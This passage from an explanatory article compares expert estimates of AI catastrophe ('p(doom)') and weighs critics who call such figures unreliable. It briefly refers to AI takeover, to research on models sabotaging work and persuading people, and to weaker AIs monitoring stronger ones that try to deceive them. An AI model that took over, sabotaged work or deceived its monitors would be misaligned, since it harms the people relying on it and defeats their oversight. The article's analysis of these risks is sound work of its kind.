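| Williams, an AI researcher | Reportedly 70% | The kind of disaster Coxon warned of | Three years | No regulation or slowdown |
| William MacAskill | 1–40% | AI takeover | None stated | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain | Everyone dies | None stated | Somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods |
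| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None stated | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None stated | None stated |

Others give no number. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but "meaningful" might be 2% or 30%.

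It is tempting to line these figures up from the most cheerful to the gloomiest, but they answer different questions. Imagine one person with a single, consistent set of beliefs:

- There is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, and a 90% chance that somebody eventually does.
- If somebody does, there is a 40% chance that it takes over.
- If it takes over, there is a 25% chance that everyone dies.

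Newspapers could report any of five numbers as this person's p(doom). The person puts the chance of a takeover at 40% given superintelligence and 36% at any time. They put the chance of extinction at 10% given superintelligence, 9% at any time, and 5% from a superintelligence built in the next ten years.

Different time limits can hide large disagreements between estimates. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year, more than thirty times as high. Williams's figure also assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. If a treaty did so next year, the figure would no longer apply, but it wouldn't have been proved wrong.

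Details like these get lost easily. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words correctly, including "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which would put the same risk into less than half the time. Forecasts of catastrophe can also be confused with forecasts of extinction, though a catastrophe can leave nearly everyone alive. In a survey of 272 experts, which Axios shows in a chart, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5% if companies carry on as they are.

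Time will test the most pessimistic short-term estimates, although nobody would be alive to see them confirmed. Suppose somebody in 2026 thinks the risk of extinction over the next three years is equally likely to be 70% or 3%. If people are still alive at the end, the chance that the higher figure was right falls from 50% to about 24%. That is a substantial drop, but it doesn't settle which figure was right.

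### Numbers without data

Shendruk thinks the figures are worse than useless and calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on more than a hundred years of flying. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no comparable cases to count. Hinton likewise calls his own estimate a wild guess.

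Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters have no special evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's, and that putting a number on speculation only makes it look respectable. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time worrying about an alien invasion.

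The critics are right that the figures aren't statistics. Collecting data on harm from present AI wouldn't fix this. As titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend line through the few deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the one people fear. Averaging a thousand guesses wouldn't help much either, because it cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that everybody shares, such as a failure to imagine how fast AI would improve.

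The estimates can draw on some evidence. Before a new rocket has flown, engineers can estimate its chance of failure because they have tested its engines, valves and software. Researchers have also tested parts of the argument about superintelligence, including how well AI persuades people, how often models sabotage work and how training spreads bad habits. But they tested weaker systems in safer conditions, so the results are much less useful than those of an engine test, though they can still make some estimates hard to defend.

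The objection also applies to the claim that the danger is negligible, which needs evidence too. The comparison with aliens is weak because no company is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring aliens to Earth.

Shendruk also points out that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is a fair warning about how readily people believe such predictions, but it is weaker evidence about their accuracy, because anyone alive to check will find that humanity hasn't ended yet. Forecasters' accuracy can be checked on smaller questions, where the experts' record is unimpressive, as the 2023 survey's organisers admitted.

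Andrew Lohn takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence, and that an expert's best guess may be the best evidence available. But he thinks analysts shouldn't have to reduce their uncertainty to a single probability, and he recommends other ways to express it. For someone deciding how much to spend on safety, a range such as 1% to 40% shows the uncertainty better than a single figure of 10%. But it doesn't make the decision easier, because it leaves open whether the spending should be large or enormous.

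Better data might narrow the range of estimates if it addressed the points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. Koçak and colleagues compared the two sides' arguments about existential risk and found that they seldom disagreed about present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear with each breakthrough, as they have with earlier technologies, and expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. Another benchmark record would change neither view, but experiments on whether weaker AIs can reliably catch stronger ones trying to deceive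 them would directly address the disagreement.
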